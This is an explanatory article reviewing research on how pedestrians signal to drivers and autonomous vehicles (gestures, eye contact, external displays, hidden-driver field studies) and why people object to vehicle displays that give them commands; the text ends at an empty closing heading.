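# Two-way communication between pedestrians and autonomous vehicles: gestures, replies and the objection to being given orders

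## What happens when a pedestrian meets a car, and what changes when nobody is driving?

In two-way communication between a pedestrian and an autonomous vehicle, the pedestrian signals, and the vehicle interprets the signal and replies accordingly. An autonomous vehicle drives itself, with no human attending to the road. With an ordinary car, pedestrians deal with a driver. They can wave, hesitate or step off the kerb, and the driver can slow down, beckon them across or keep going. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, describe this as negotiation, in which both parties attend to the same goal and coordinate their actions to reach it.

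Designers have mostly tried to replace the driver's half of that negotiation, usually with an external human-machine interface (eHMI), which uses lights, text, symbols, projections or sounds to send messages to people outside the vehicle. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications on the subject and identifies a 2013 Google filing as the first known patent for such an interface. Proposed designs include light bars, text displays, robotic eyes and crosswalks projected onto the road. Most of them cannot receive a reply.

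### One encounter at 30 km/h

A pedestrian reaches the kerb at a crossing with no traffic lights while a car is 40 m away, travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. If the car keeps that speed, it arrives in 4.8 seconds.

At 8.3 m/s, a driver who brakes comfortably, at about 2 m/s², needs roughly 17 m to stop (v²/2a = 8.3² ÷ 4). That leaves 23 m before braking has to start, which the car covers in about 2.7 seconds. In that time the driver and pedestrian have to settle who goes first, and the driver has to react. A one-second reaction uses up about 8 m of the 23.

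The pedestrian can watch how fast the car is approaching, and the driver can watch where the pedestrian stands, which way their body faces and whether they are still walking. Much of this is implicit signalling, meaning movement that serves another purpose but also informs others. Braking slows the car and suggests to the pedestrian that the driver is giving way. Stepping onto the road begins the crossing and puts pressure on the driver to stop.

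An explicit signal is an act done only to communicate, such as a raised hand, a nod or a flash of the headlights. A pedestrian who holds up a palm towards the car is making a request, a signal used to ask for something that the other side may refuse. A driver who nods back is giving an acknowledgement, a reply showing that the driver has noticed this particular person or understood the signal. A driver can acknowledge a request and still refuse it, for example by lifting a finger from the wheel and driving on.

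Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) report in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* that explicit signals are rare. Exchanges are common, though, if movement and gaze also count as cues. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, summarise work by Pipkorn and colleagues (2025), who tracked movement, gaze and waving in everyday American traffic. The driver and the pedestrian both gave cues in 60% of encounters, usually near the start, and later only one of them was still signalling.

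Eye contact is harder to classify, because a person who looks at a car may be checking on it or trying to get the driver's attention. It also seems to matter less than people think. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) showed online volunteers photographs of a car at six distances and in nine kinds of light. One group of 180 judged whether anyone was in the driver's seat, and another 180 judged where the driver was looking. The table compares some of their results with the 30 km/h encounter.

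| Car's distance | Time to arrival at steady speed | Braking needed to stop at the crossing | What viewers could not make out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 3.6 s | 1.2 m/s² | Whether there was a driver (over 90%) |
| 15 m | 1.8 s | 2.3 m/s² | Where the driver was looking (91%) |
| 10 m | 1.2 s | 3.5 m/s² | Whether there was a driver (about 60%) |
| 5 m | 0.6 s | 6.9 m/s² | Where the driver was looking (about 60%) |

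By the time a pedestrian can make out a driver's eyes, it is too late for the driver to brake comfortably. Yet 66% of the volunteers said they try to make eye contact before crossing, and 79% believed they could do it through a windscreen, a figure that fell to 53% after the test. AlAdawy and colleagues suspect that people look at the car, see it slow, and think their look was the reason.

The percentages probably overstate the difficulty. Looking at a photograph on a home monitor is a poor substitute for standing at the kerb, and the driver in the pictures sat still, whereas a real one might wave an arm. The percentages also apply to a car that is still on its way. Once it has slowed to a crawl a few metres away, the pedestrian and driver have time to see each other's faces and hands, and a nod can settle who goes first.

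### What goes when the driver goes

Pedestrians can still read a car's motion when nobody is driving. An autonomous vehicle can begin braking 23 m into the encounter as a person would, and a pedestrian who could not have seen a driver at that range loses no information. Whether motion alone is enough is disputed.

When nobody is driving, pedestrians lose the reply meant for a single person. If two people are waiting at the kerb, a driver can look at one of them and nod. When a car only slows down, neither person can tell which of them it is slowing for, or whether it is slowing for a junction further on. Pedestrians also lose somebody to signal to. They can still raise a hand, but cannot tell whether the vehicle will register it as a request.

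In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) broke the normal encounter into steps to find where it would fail. The pedestrian and driver approach, the pedestrian makes eye contact, the driver returns it and indicates who will give way, and one of them goes. Without a driver, the sequence fails at the eye contact, and the researchers expected people to try to repair it by searching for a driver, staring at the empty seat or even trying to talk to it.

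They also thought that part of the loss would not matter. People look hard at drivers partly to make them comply, but nobody needs to give "the look" to a machine that follows set rules, because it has no moods to influence. They thought being noticed would still matter. The argument about "the look" is persuasive where the pedestrian plainly has priority. It is weaker where the vehicle may properly go first, because a pedestrian there has a reason to ask for something the rules do not already grant.

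An external interface can fill part of the gap, and which part depends on the message. Suppose a panel on the front of the vehicle lights up as it starts to slow at 20 m. If the panel reads BRAKING, it gives a status message, which researchers call allocentric, telling people what the vehicle is doing or will do. If it reads WALK, it gives a command, which they call egocentric, telling the pedestrian what to do. *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a general leaning towards allocentric messages. Neither message acknowledges a pedestrian's raised hand, because the panel would read the same if the hand had never been raised.

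### The ghost drivers

Before driverless cars were common enough to study, researchers simulated them. In early 2015, Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver in a costume shaped like a car seat, with gaps for the arms and a see-through panel over the face, and sent the apparently empty car around the Stanford campus. They added dummy sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car" to make sure people noticed. Cameras recorded 67 people encountering the car, 49 at a car park exit and 18 at a traffic circle popular with cyclists. Of the 30 who gave interviews, 24 had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver, and 26 thought it was driving itself.

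Nearly everyone crossed as usual. On the second day the driver imitated a car with unreliable pedestrian detection by approaching faster, stopping later and rolling forward again just as people were about to step out. This produced the hesitation and searching the team had predicted. Two people walked around the car, and both looked for a driver to clear up the confusion. The researchers concluded that designers could expect most people to behave normally, perhaps without any special signals. The trial was small, took place on a campus in Silicon Valley and had no comparison run with a visible driver, and pedestrians already had the right of way at the car park exit.

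Other teams also hid the driver. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024) lists variants including tinted windscreens, mirror film, dummy steering wheels and control from the passenger seat, though the seat costume remained the most popular. The results differed. Lundgren and colleagues (2017), whose study AlAdawy and colleagues describe, used a right-hand-drive car with a dummy wheel on the left. Many of their participants said they would not cross in front of a driverless vehicle, because nothing confirmed that they had been seen. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (Li, Currano and colleagues, 2020) reported that pedestrians did change their behaviour in a Dutch field study of 130 people. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) compared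 three hidden-driver studies and found no consensus. One study found that pedestrians were less comfortable, while the other two found much the same crossing behaviour.

Part of the explanation may be that the studies told participants different things. Lee and Domeyer cite Mohammad and colleagues (2024), who observed that studies tended to find a difference when they told participants about automated vehicles and often found none when they did not. Berge and colleagues (2025) found that 30% of cyclists noticed the missing driver unprompted, and 98% did once the experimenters drew their attention to it. A calm crossing in front of a ghost driver is therefore evidence that the car's motion works as a signal, but weaker evidence that people are content to deal with an empty car, since some of them did not notice that the driver was missing.

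The most telling result for two-way communication is that pedestrians signalled to a car whose driver's seat looked empty, though it had no means of answering them. Large and colleagues drove a Nissan Leaf with a hidden driver around the University of Nottingham and filmed 520 pedestrians. Sixty-three of them (12%) gestured at the car: nine signalled that they meant to cross, seven tried to interact with the driver, and 47 said thank you. Some of them surely thought that someone was driving. Of 64 people who answered a survey, 33 believed the car was driving itself and 20 were unsure. A researcher also sat in plain view in the back.

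Researchers still use hidden drivers, but they can now also study real driverless vehicles. For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed Americans who had encountered them on public roads.

### One-way and two-way designs

The Nottingham car shows how most external interfaces work. Its displays had a state for driving autonomously, a state for scanning the road, and states for giving way to people on the left, the right or both sides. A hidden human and a colleague with push-buttons stood in for the software, but the design they acted out has three steps:

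1. **Detect.** The vehicle picks out a pedestrian who may want to cross.
2. **Decide.** It works out whether to give way.
3. **Notify.** It brakes or drives on, and the external interface announces which.

A pedestrian can influence this process by arriving, walking or stopping, but the design has no step that treats a wave as a message and answers it. When any of the 47 people who thanked the car did so, the display continued with whatever it was due to show next.

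A two-way design starts with the person:

1. **Signal.** The pedestrian raises a hand, steps forward or waves the vehicle on.
2. **Recognise.** The vehicle works out what the signal means and whether this vehicle is its addressee.
3. **Decide.** It grants the request or refuses it.
4. **Reply.** It shows that person that it has understood, and what it will do.
5. **Move.** It brakes or continues, in agreement with the reply.

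Both kinds of design can display the same words. Epke, Kooijman and de Winter (2021), in *I See Your Gesture*, tested both in virtual reality with the message "I SEE YOU". In one condition, the car yielded in half of the trials regardless of what the participant did, and showed the message as it began to slow. In another, the car yielded only if the participant raised a hand while it was between 50 m and 30 m away, and it then braked and lit the message together. Even a raised hand worked in only half of the trials. In the rest, the car drove on with its display dark, so the gesture got no reply.

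Epke and colleagues' car approached at 50 km/h, so it took about 1.4 seconds to cross the stretch in which it could accept a gesture. At 30 km/h, a car has 2.7 seconds, or 23 m, before comfortable braking must begin. In that time it has to recognise the gesture and choose an answer, and the pedestrian has to read the reply. Every half-second the car spends on its part uses up 4 m.

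## How do pedestrians show drivers what they want?

Pedestrians signal to drivers both implicitly and explicitly, from a glance at the car to a wave of thanks. The table lists the usual signals, ordered roughly by how hard it is for the pedestrian to back out afterwards.

| What the pedestrian does | What a driver can take from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the car | They have probably noticed it | Whether they want to cross at all |
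| Turns their body to the road | They may want to cross here | When they will go |
| Stands at the kerb | They are waiting for something | Whether it is a gap, a bus or a friend |
| Steps down | They mean to cross soon | Whether they will stop if the car keeps coming |
| Walks out | They are crossing | Whether they have seen the car |
| Raises a palm | They want a vehicle to stop | Which vehicle, and whether they will go before it has stopped |
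| Waves the car on | They will wait | Whether the people beside them will wait too |
| Thanks the driver | They think the driver gave way | Whether anyone else is about to follow them |

The signals in the last three rows commit pedestrians differently from a step into the road. A pedestrian who steps out is physically at risk and has to step back to undo it. Waving a car on carries no immediate risk, but it is a promise, and the driver may be accelerating by the time the pedestrian changes their mind.

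The small movements near the top of the table are important. *Agreeing To Cross* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) describes an experiment by Schmidt and Färber in which participants who saw only pedestrians' paths could not judge correctly who was about to cross. Posture and the movement of the head and legs seem to give people the additional information they need to make that judgement.

Hand signals are often unclear. *Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) collects the common ones from earlier studies. A hand raised overhead asks a car to stop or pull over, while a hand raised to head height is a thank-you or a greeting. An arm held out at chest level means stop, and an arm swinging from side to side at chest or hip level tells the car to go first. However, the videos that Mahdi and colleagues worked from also include a side-to-side wave meaning "Stop it!". Brand and Schmitz,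 who collected those videos, gave "Calling a Taxi" its own category, so a raised hand could be ambiguous to a driverless taxi, because the pedestrian might be hailing it or only asking it to stop.

### How rare are gestures?

The most detailed count comes from cameras behind the windscreens of two cars. Rasouli and colleagues picked 346 short clips from about 240 hours of driving, with 276 from Kremenchuk in Ukraine, 55 from Toronto and a handful from Hamburg, New York and Lviv. The clips contained 654 samples of pedestrian behaviour. The researchers coded pedestrians as looking if they inspected the approaching car, typically for a second or more, and as glancing if they inspected it more briefly.

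They report that pedestrians paid attention to the traffic in more than 90% of cases. This figure excludes 152 people who were already crossing when the clip began and did not look during it, and 56 whose intentions were unclear. Of the remaining 446, 409 (92%) looked or glanced. Excluding the 152 is reasonable because they may have looked before the clip began, but if none of them had, the share would drop to 68%.

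The same researchers conclude that nods and hand gestures occurred in 15% of cases, in response to something the driver did. People used them to thank or acknowledge the driver, or to give way. The counts behind the 15% give several different percentages depending on the denominator, though others have cited it as a share of crossings.

| Signal | Number seen | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nods and hand gestures | 24 | 162 recorded responses | 14.8% |
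| Nods and hand gestures | 24 | 446 samples analysed | 5.4% |
| Nods and hand gestures | 24 | 654 samples in all | 3.7% |
| Hand gestures alone | 13 | 654 samples in all | 2.0% |

The 15% therefore looks like a share of responses. The other 138 responses were changes of movement, the most common being to stop, which 71 pedestrians did. The second and third rows may slightly overstate the number of people, since one person could both nod and wave.

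Mahdi and colleagues report a lower figure, with fewer than 2% of pedestrians who turn their head or eyes towards traffic before crossing also making an explicit gesture. They take this from *Understanding Pedestrian Behavior in Complex Traffic Scenes*, a 2018 paper on how people communicate with drivers before they cross, by the same team as the windscreen study. A count of gestures made before crossing would miss anyone who thanks the driver halfway over. The figure is also very close to the 2.0% in the last row of the table, so the "15%" and the "under 2%" may describe much the same behaviour.

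The other figure for how often pedestrians communicate explicitly is 2.7% of road-crossing events. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) credits it to Dey and Terken's *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles* (2017). Dey and Terken coded video of busy traffic, where people had to negotiate efficiently, and judged explicit communication "rare to non-existent". Busy traffic should have been a good place to find gestures, so their result is hard to explain by a lack of traffic.

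Thanking accounts for much of the remaining variation in gesture rates. In Nottingham, 12% of pedestrians gestured at Large and colleagues' car, but only 3% did if thank-yous are excluded. The 3% is probably the better starting point for estimating how often people ask a vehicle for something, while the 12% is better for estimating how often a vehicle will detect a moving hand.

Pedestrians' accounts of their own behaviour are fairly close to what the video shows, at least for hand gestures. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* summarises a study in which researchers asked pedestrians at a zebra crossing without traffic lights how they had signalled that they wanted to cross. Only 4% mentioned a hand gesture and 9% mentioned stepping into the road, while 84% said they had tried to make eye contact.

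### Looking to see and looking to be seen

That 84% and the 92% who looked in the windscreen study may describe different things, even though they seem to agree. Rasouli and colleagues define a pedestrian's first look as communication because, in their view, the person is both assessing the surroundings and expressing an intention to the approaching vehicles. AlAdawy and colleagues distinguish looking to see from looking to tell the driver something, but a camera on the car records the same turned head in both cases.

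Much of the looking in the windscreen study fits the first purpose, judging a gap. Nobody crossed without looking when the car was less than two seconds away. More than half of the crossings without a look happened when the car was over ten seconds away, a group that included cars coming to a stop. Adults looked for longer as the car's arrival time rose to about seven seconds, but for much less time if it was further off or had stopped. Older people looked for about a second longer than others. These findings don't settle the matter, because someone asking the driver to stop would also have no reason to keep looking at a car that had already stopped.

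There is better evidence that a pedestrian's look affects drivers, whatever the pedestrian meant by it. AlAdawy and colleagues cite a field experiment by Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier in which significantly more drivers stopped at a crossing when the pedestrian looked them in the eye than when the pedestrian looked above their head. The focus-group paper describes a compatible result from a study from the driver's perspective, in which drivers approached the crossing faster and slowed less progressively without eye contact.

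A pedestrian's look can therefore signal something to the driver even if the pedestrian sees no response. The driver sees the pedestrian's face in the open air, while the pedestrian has to look through a windscreen. When volunteers in AlAdawy and colleagues' study thought they could tell where the driver was looking, they chose correctly between two answers about 60% of the time.

An autonomous vehicle can use a turned head as evidence that a pedestrian knows it is there, but should not treat it as a request. A vehicle that stopped for everyone who looked at it would stop for nearly everyone at the kerb, including people checking whether they had time to wait for it to pass. A long stare may even mean that the vehicle has done something odd. According to AlAdawy and colleagues, Dey and Terken suggest that pedestrians look for eye contact only when a car behaves unexpectedly.

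### What a raised hand achieves

An experiment in Qatar tested whether signals that pedestrians rarely use can still be effective. In *Assessment of different pedestrian communication strategies for improving driver behavior* (Almukdad, Muley and colleagues, 2023), members of the research team posed as pedestrians at three marked crossings, two of them urban, on slip lanes where traffic turns right at a junction with traffic lights. The team worked by day and by night at weekends and recorded what 5,419 drivers did.

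| What the pedestrian did | Drivers who yielded | Compared with the base condition |
|---|---|---|
| Base condition | 2.00% | 1 |
| Hand gesture | 12.81% | 6.4 times |
| "Attempt" | 19.59% | 9.8 times |
| "Attempt" while wearing a vest | 24.60% | 12.3 times |

Later papers sometimes confuse the effect of gesturing with the effect of speed. Mahdi and colleagues write that drivers in Qatar yielded 2.8 times as often when pedestrians gestured. In the original study, drivers who approached slowly were 2.8 times as likely to yield as those who approached fast. The effect of the hand gesture was more than twice the 2.8 usually cited for it.

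The larger figure is also easy to overstate, because it starts from a base of 2% and about seven drivers in eight still drove past a raised hand. At the zebra crossing in the focus-group paper, vehicles failed to give way in only 34% of observations, so yielding could not have risen sixfold. In Qatar, yielding also depended on the driver's speed and the pedestrian's sex, and drivers yielded significantly more often to women than to men.

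One advantage of the experiment over observation is that a researcher posing as a pedestrian can gesture regardless of what the driver seems likely to do. People who gesture of their own accord may choose drivers who are already slowing, which would make gestures look more persuasive than they are. Zhuang and Wu's 2014 study, which Mahdi and colleagues draw on, likewise found that gestures increased yielding at uncontrolled mid-block crossings.

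If the "attempt" was a move to begin crossing, as its name suggests, then starting to move persuaded more drivers than a hand gesture did. That is consistent with what pedestrians do unprompted, since they move far more often than they wave, even though moving is more dangerous.

### Where there is no crossing

All of these studies concern people crossing a road. Researchers have speculated that explicit signals would be more common in shared spaces, where planners have removed kerbs, markings and traffic lights so that vehicles and pedestrians mix. People there meet vehicles from every angle, and neither side has a marked place to wait.

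Wang, Worrall and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*, studied video from 52 drives over 14 months at and near the University of Sydney. A person drove a small electric vehicle, fitted with sensors for automation, at about 7.6 km/h through two pedestrian areas and an underground car park. The researchers recorded an interaction whenever somebody reacted to the vehicle, and counted a group acting together as one. They found 304 interactions in about 5.6 hours.

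Pedestrians again communicated mostly through movement. They changed their path in 36% of interactions, moved aside from a standing position in 13%, and stopped to let the vehicle through in 7%. In 42% they gazed at it with apparent curiosity. They smiled in 9%, but nodded in only three interactions and gestured to give way in only two. Walking pace and open space seem to have encouraged facial expressions more than hand gestures.

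These percentages exclude anyone who ignored the vehicle. The driver also communicated with pedestrians as little as possible, so people who might have answered a wave did not get one.

A few of the Sydney encounters include signals that would not appear in a study of crossings. In one, six people playing with a ball were blocking the vehicle's way. One of them noticed the vehicle, crossed his hands in front of his chest to stop the game, got the others to leave a path and then gestured for the vehicle to come through. Only the last signal was for the driver, and a vehicle that took the crossed hands as an order to itself would have misread the situation. In 25 interactions (8%), people alerted companions who had not noticed the vehicle.

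Pedestrians also communicate with drivers about things other than who goes first. *Mapping Pedestrian-to-Driver Gestures* (2024) examined 20 Reddit discussions, containing 1,094 comments, about how pedestrians start an exchange with a driver. People described gestures for showing urgency, negotiating space, giving warnings and expressing needs beyond the wish to cross. The gestures varied with the person, the culture and the place. The discussions give a reasonable idea of the range of gestures but not of how often pedestrians use each one, because people post about memorable encounters more than routine ones.

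A vocabulary of gestures that covers only crossing leaves out warnings. Bossen and colleagues distinguish gestures about what the pedestrian is going to do (self-intention) from gestures about what somebody else should do (cross-intention). A pedestrian may also, they add, be passing on information about the scene, for instance by acting as a lookout for a place the driver cannot see. Suppose a person on the pavement who doesn't want to cross holds up a palm because a child is behind a parked van. If a vehicle interprets the palm as a request to cross, finds that the person is standing still and drives on, it has missed the warning about the child.

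### When movement runs out

Gestures are rare partly because movement is enough to settle most encounters. The car slows, the pedestrian crosses, and a wave would add little. The average rate of gesturing across all crossings is therefore a poor guide to how often pedestrians gesture when movement hasn't settled who goes first.

At the crossing with no traffic lights, the car may stop 5 m short while the pedestrian is still on the kerb. Neither is moving, so neither can learn anything from the other's speed. They may both keep waiting, or both start at once, see each other move and stop again. A hand gesture can end this in about a second. Mahdi and colleagues argue that gestures, or at least a turn of the head, are necessary in such deadlocks because the formal rules do not resolve them.

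Rasouli and colleagues saw pedestrians decline to cross even though the driver had slowed or stopped. Some were hesitating, and others were explicitly giving way, often with a hand gesture. Apart from the gesture, the two may look the same from the car. Waiting longer can help if the pedestrian is hesitating, but if the pedestrian has waved the car on, it only delays them both.

The longest standoff in Sydney, by contrast, lasted two and a half minutes because a wheelchair user and two helpers were blocking a narrow entrance and didn't know the vehicle was behind them. A passing woman spoke to them, got them to clear the way, and then smiled and nodded at the driver. The ability to read gestures would not have shortened the wait, because the three people were not making any.

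*Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues, 2025) examined video of ordinary driving in which drivers yielded to pedestrians. Gestures were more common in ambiguous situations than in regulated ones, which supports the idea that people gesture more where the rules don't settle who goes first. The implications for autonomous vehicles are less simple, because the drivers used gestures to sort out the right of way, while the pedestrians used them to say thank you.

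On that evidence, an autonomous vehicle in an ambiguous spot needs to signal "after you" more than it needs to understand the same signal from a pedestrian. However, the sample biases this result because it contains only encounters in which the driver yielded, so it would largely miss pedestrians who waved a car through. It also records what people do when a driver can wave first. Without a driver, the pedestrian may have to gesture first, and people do seem willing to gesture when it has an effect. In Epke and colleagues' virtual-reality study, where a raised hand could make the car yield, participants gestured in 70% of encounters.

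## Why do people object to vehicles that tell them what to do?

Unlike Epke and colleagues' virtual car, most vehicles with an external interface take no requests, and some people feel that these vehicles order them about. Nguyen, Holländer and colleagues encountered this complaint when they tested coloured patterns that a car projects onto the road ahead of it (*Designing for Projection-based Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians*, 2019; copy posted online in 2024).

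The patterns used the colours of traffic lights. Red waves spread out in front of the car while it was moving and turned yellow as it slowed. Once it had stopped, green bars like the stripes of a crossing moved over the road, then turned red when the car was about to set off. The designers based the waves on sonar and on the raked gravel of Japanese gardens, which they considered calming.

Eighteen people tried the design in virtual reality. They stood at a marked crossing at dusk, with no traffic lights and nobody in the approaching car, and met it four times in random order:

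- The car's sensors worked throughout.
- The car detected the pedestrian and stopped, but lost track of them while they were crossing.
- The car began to slow, then lost track of the pedestrian before it had stopped.
- The car never detected the pedestrian and drove through.

The laboratory was too small for participants to cross the whole street, but they could step off the pavement to show that they wanted to. The researchers interviewed them after each encounter and again at the end.

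One participant disliked feeling "like the car was commanding me to do things". Two others said there was "no negotiation". A fourth, who had stepped forward to make her intention clear, asked why the display had not gone back to green. Nguyen and colleagues attributed the lack of negotiation to the car not responding to gestures in real time. They recommended that vehicles interpret common pedestrian behaviour, such as stepping onto the road or making a hand gesture, and show how they have interpreted it.

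The evidence for that recommendation is thin. The researchers counted four of the 18 participants whose remarks supported it, and 17 whose remarks favoured matching the colours to the car's motion. They tested no other display, so nobody knows whether a different one would have drawn fewer complaints. They also made the car's sensors fail in three of the four scenarios, so the woman who stepped forward and got no answer may have been facing a car that could not detect her.

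The person who felt commanded was not one of the two who missed negotiation. One of those two mistook the projections for the car's normal lighting and used the car's speed to decide when to cross. The other did not know whom the light was for. Both missed getting an answer, and neither seems to have felt ordered about.

People may object to instructions from a vehicle for different reasons. They may think that a car has no right to give orders, or that nobody can tell whom it is addressing. They may worry that the order is wrong and that they will be the ones who get hurt. Or they may resent an order that nothing they do can change.

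### Commands are easy to follow

Anyone who objects to commands has to account for how well they work. In *Survey on eHMI concepts* (2019), Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter showed 1,319 people from 75 countries a photograph of a car approaching a crossing, with different messages on its bumper. For each message, they asked whether people would feel safe to cross in front of the car. The table gives the share who said yes.

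| Message on the car | In green | In white | In red |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALK | 85.6% | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| WILL STOP | 69.5% | 66.2% | 56.9% |
| Colour only, no text | 24.7% | 14.7% | 19.6% |

The command did better than the status message in every colour, by 16 percentage points in green. It also left fewer people unsure, at 5.2% compared with 9.8% in green. Colour alone persuaded few people, and one respondent asked of the empty red display, "for whom is red?"

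Messages telling people not to cross could change fewer people's decisions, because most respondents would not have crossed in front of an empty display. When the display read DON'T WALK or WON'T STOP, about three-quarters said they would not feel safe, but between 16.6% and 20.4% said they would.

In an earlier survey, the same team asked 1,466 people to rate the clarity of 28 images, videos and patent drawings of interfaces from car and technology companies. Designs with text were generally rated clearest. Commands and status messages did not differ consistently, but the four clearest designs all had text that addressed the pedestrian, such as "go ahead" or "Waiting for You to Cross". The designs also differed in many other ways, including whether people saw a still or a video, so the later survey is a better test of wording.

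In *External human-machine interfaces*, Eisma, Reiff and colleagues (2021) examined how people interpret such messages. They showed 103 engineering students a photograph of a car with one of six messages on its bumper, and asked them to press a key to answer yes or no to the statement "I can cross". Two of the messages were commands and two were status messages. The other two, GO and STOP, could be either, since STOP could mean that the car was about to stop or that the pedestrian should. Afterwards the students rated each message's clarity from 0 to 10.

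| Message | Type | Mean clarity rating | Most common decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DON'T WALK | Command | 9.05 | Do not cross |
| WALK | Command | 8.74 | Cross |
| DRIVING | Status | 7.60 | Do not cross |
| BRAKING | Status | 7.19 | Cross |
| GO | Could be either | 6.66 | Cross |
| STOP | Could be either | 5.75 | Do not cross |

The researchers also measured clarity by how much the students agreed with one another. The score was twice the distance between 50% and the percentage who pressed yes, so it would be 90% if 95% pressed yes and zero if half did. The two commands scored highest, while BRAKING and STOP scored lowest and took the longest to answer.

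Significance tests in Reiff's *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Autonomous Vehicles*, the master's thesis behind the experiment, show a less uniform result. Students rated both commands significantly clearer than both status messages, and agreed more about WALK than about BRAKING. But for cars that were not giving way, they agreed more about DON'T WALK than about DRIVING only when they had no other task. The difference disappeared in the two-thirds of trials in which they also had to remember two or five digits.

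Eisma and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage of commands. The first is that people find it easier to interpret a message from their own point of view than from somebody else's. The students' answers to GO and STOP fit this explanation, since most took the words as addressed to them. The second is that BRAKING is ambiguous, because a car can brake for many reasons and may not stop. DRIVING did better than BRAKING, which suggests that the second explanation matters a good deal, since both words describe the car but DRIVING leaves little doubt that it is not stopping.

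If so, the advantage of commands should shrink on a real street, where a pedestrian can see whether a braking car is stopping. Both teams used still photographs, partly to exclude the effect of the car's motion. The photographs had a person in the driver's seat, so respondents who would have resented orders from an empty car were never shown one.

### Clear and unwelcome at once

A pedestrian who reads WILL STOP learns what the car is going to do and still has to decide whether to cross. WALK is quick to follow because the car has already made that decision, but pedestrians might dislike it for the same reason, since they expected to decide for themselves.

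Bazilinskyy and colleagues asked whether people would feel safe, and Eisma and colleagues asked whether they could cross and whether the message was clear, but neither team asked whether people minded being told what to do. A respondent could press yes for WALK, rate its clarity ten out of ten and still find it rude.

In Nguyen and colleagues' study, one person in 18 objected to being commanded, and the display contained no words. Another participant said the moving green bars seemed to be leading the way across, and did not complain about this. These responses don't justify calling commands the most resented messages as well as the clearest.

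### The right to give orders

Pedestrians already take orders from machines and from drivers, and few seem to feel insulted. Bazilinskyy and colleagues point out that a traffic light with a green walking figure is a command, and Eisma and colleagues add that a driver who waves somebody across is also telling them what to do.

However, public authorities install traffic lights, which give orders to drivers as well as pedestrians. A driver who waves a pedestrian across is giving way, whereas a car that displays STOP or DON'T WALK is claiming priority for itself. The objection that a car has no standing to give orders therefore has more force against messages that hold people back than against WALK. One Mercedes-Benz concept in the industry survey projected the word "STOP!" onto the road and moved it towards the pedestrian three times. Nguyen and colleagues' red waves appeared at a marked crossing,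 where people might reasonably expect the car to wait.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues quote two industry sources that advised against instructing people. Volvo wanted to avoid "potential confusion", and Melissa Cefkin, a researcher who worked on Nissan's interfaces, argued that a vehicle should communicate its own state and "not instruct others". In the quoted advice, neither objects that a car has no right to give instructions. Designers did not follow this advice consistently. Of the 22 concepts in the survey, 11 addressed the pedestrian, six described the vehicle, four did both, and one was unclear.

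*Improving Pedestrian Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* found that people trusted vehicles that gave commands or advice more than vehicles that gave information. In this online study, people imagined crossing a two-way street at a crosswalk with no stop sign or flashing signals, and rated their trust in vehicles that used each style of message. The mean ratings were 6.56 for commands, 6.37 for advice and 6.11 for information. This suggests that people don't generally object to cars giving orders, but the differences are modest, and people can trust a message without liking its tone.

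Tone may be easier to change than the choice between commands and status messages. *Polite speech strategies and their impact on drivers' trust in autonomous vehicles* describes two experiments on cars that speak to their own drivers. Drivers found instructions more acceptable when the car phrased them politely, and the most promising approach was giving a reason for a request and thanking the driver for cooperating. This may not carry over to pedestrians, because a driver has chosen the car and has time to listen to it, while a pedestrian at the kerb did not ask to deal with the car and may have under three seconds.

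*From Ambiguous Intentions to Reassuring Yielding* proposes an etiquette for vehicles based on Li, the Confucian tradition of ritual and proper conduct, and argues that existing interfaces prioritise function. On this view, a car that gives way should do so in a manner that people recognise as considerate. Tran and colleagues include style among the topics in research on what vehicles should communicate, and report that researchers studying pedestrians have begun to compare advisory, informative, polite and dominant messages.

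Polite phrases can be hard to classify. Nissan put "After you" on the windscreen of a concept car. Eisma and colleagues class it as a message about the vehicle, while Bazilinskyy and colleagues class it as both that and a message addressed to the pedestrian. The phrase signals that the car is giving way and invites the pedestrian to cross, without quite telling them to. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who dislike WALK would also dislike "After you".

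### Whom the message is for

This complaint covers two kinds of confusion, and commands resolve one but make the other worse. In one, pedestrians are unsure whether a message describes the car or instructs them. A participant in Nguyen and colleagues' study first thought red meant that pedestrians should wait, then decided that a light in front of a car was for the car. Bazilinskyy and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang, Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin in which a light strip was green and still when the car was waiting, and red and moving when the car was moving. Participants instead associated green with a moving car and red with a stopping one.

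Single words can be just as bad. Most of the Delft students would not cross in front of a car marked STOP, but most people in an online study by Fridman and colleagues thought that they could. The word was white in Delft and red in the online study. Eisma and colleagues, who discuss the online study, suspect that people associated the red version with a brake light. They recommend keeping both STOP and GO off vehicles. WALK avoids the ambiguity because it can only refer to the pedestrian.

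The other confusion is about which pedestrian the command is for. Suppose a woman is waiting at the crossing and a man is standing 10 m further along the kerb, beyond a parked van. The car stops for her and displays WALK. The man can read it too, and if he steps out from behind the van, he is following an instruction meant only for her. The message BRAKING would have been true for both of them, though he might still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. This confusion is one of the main reasons researchers advise against commands, whether or not anyone is offended by them.

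### When the order is wrong

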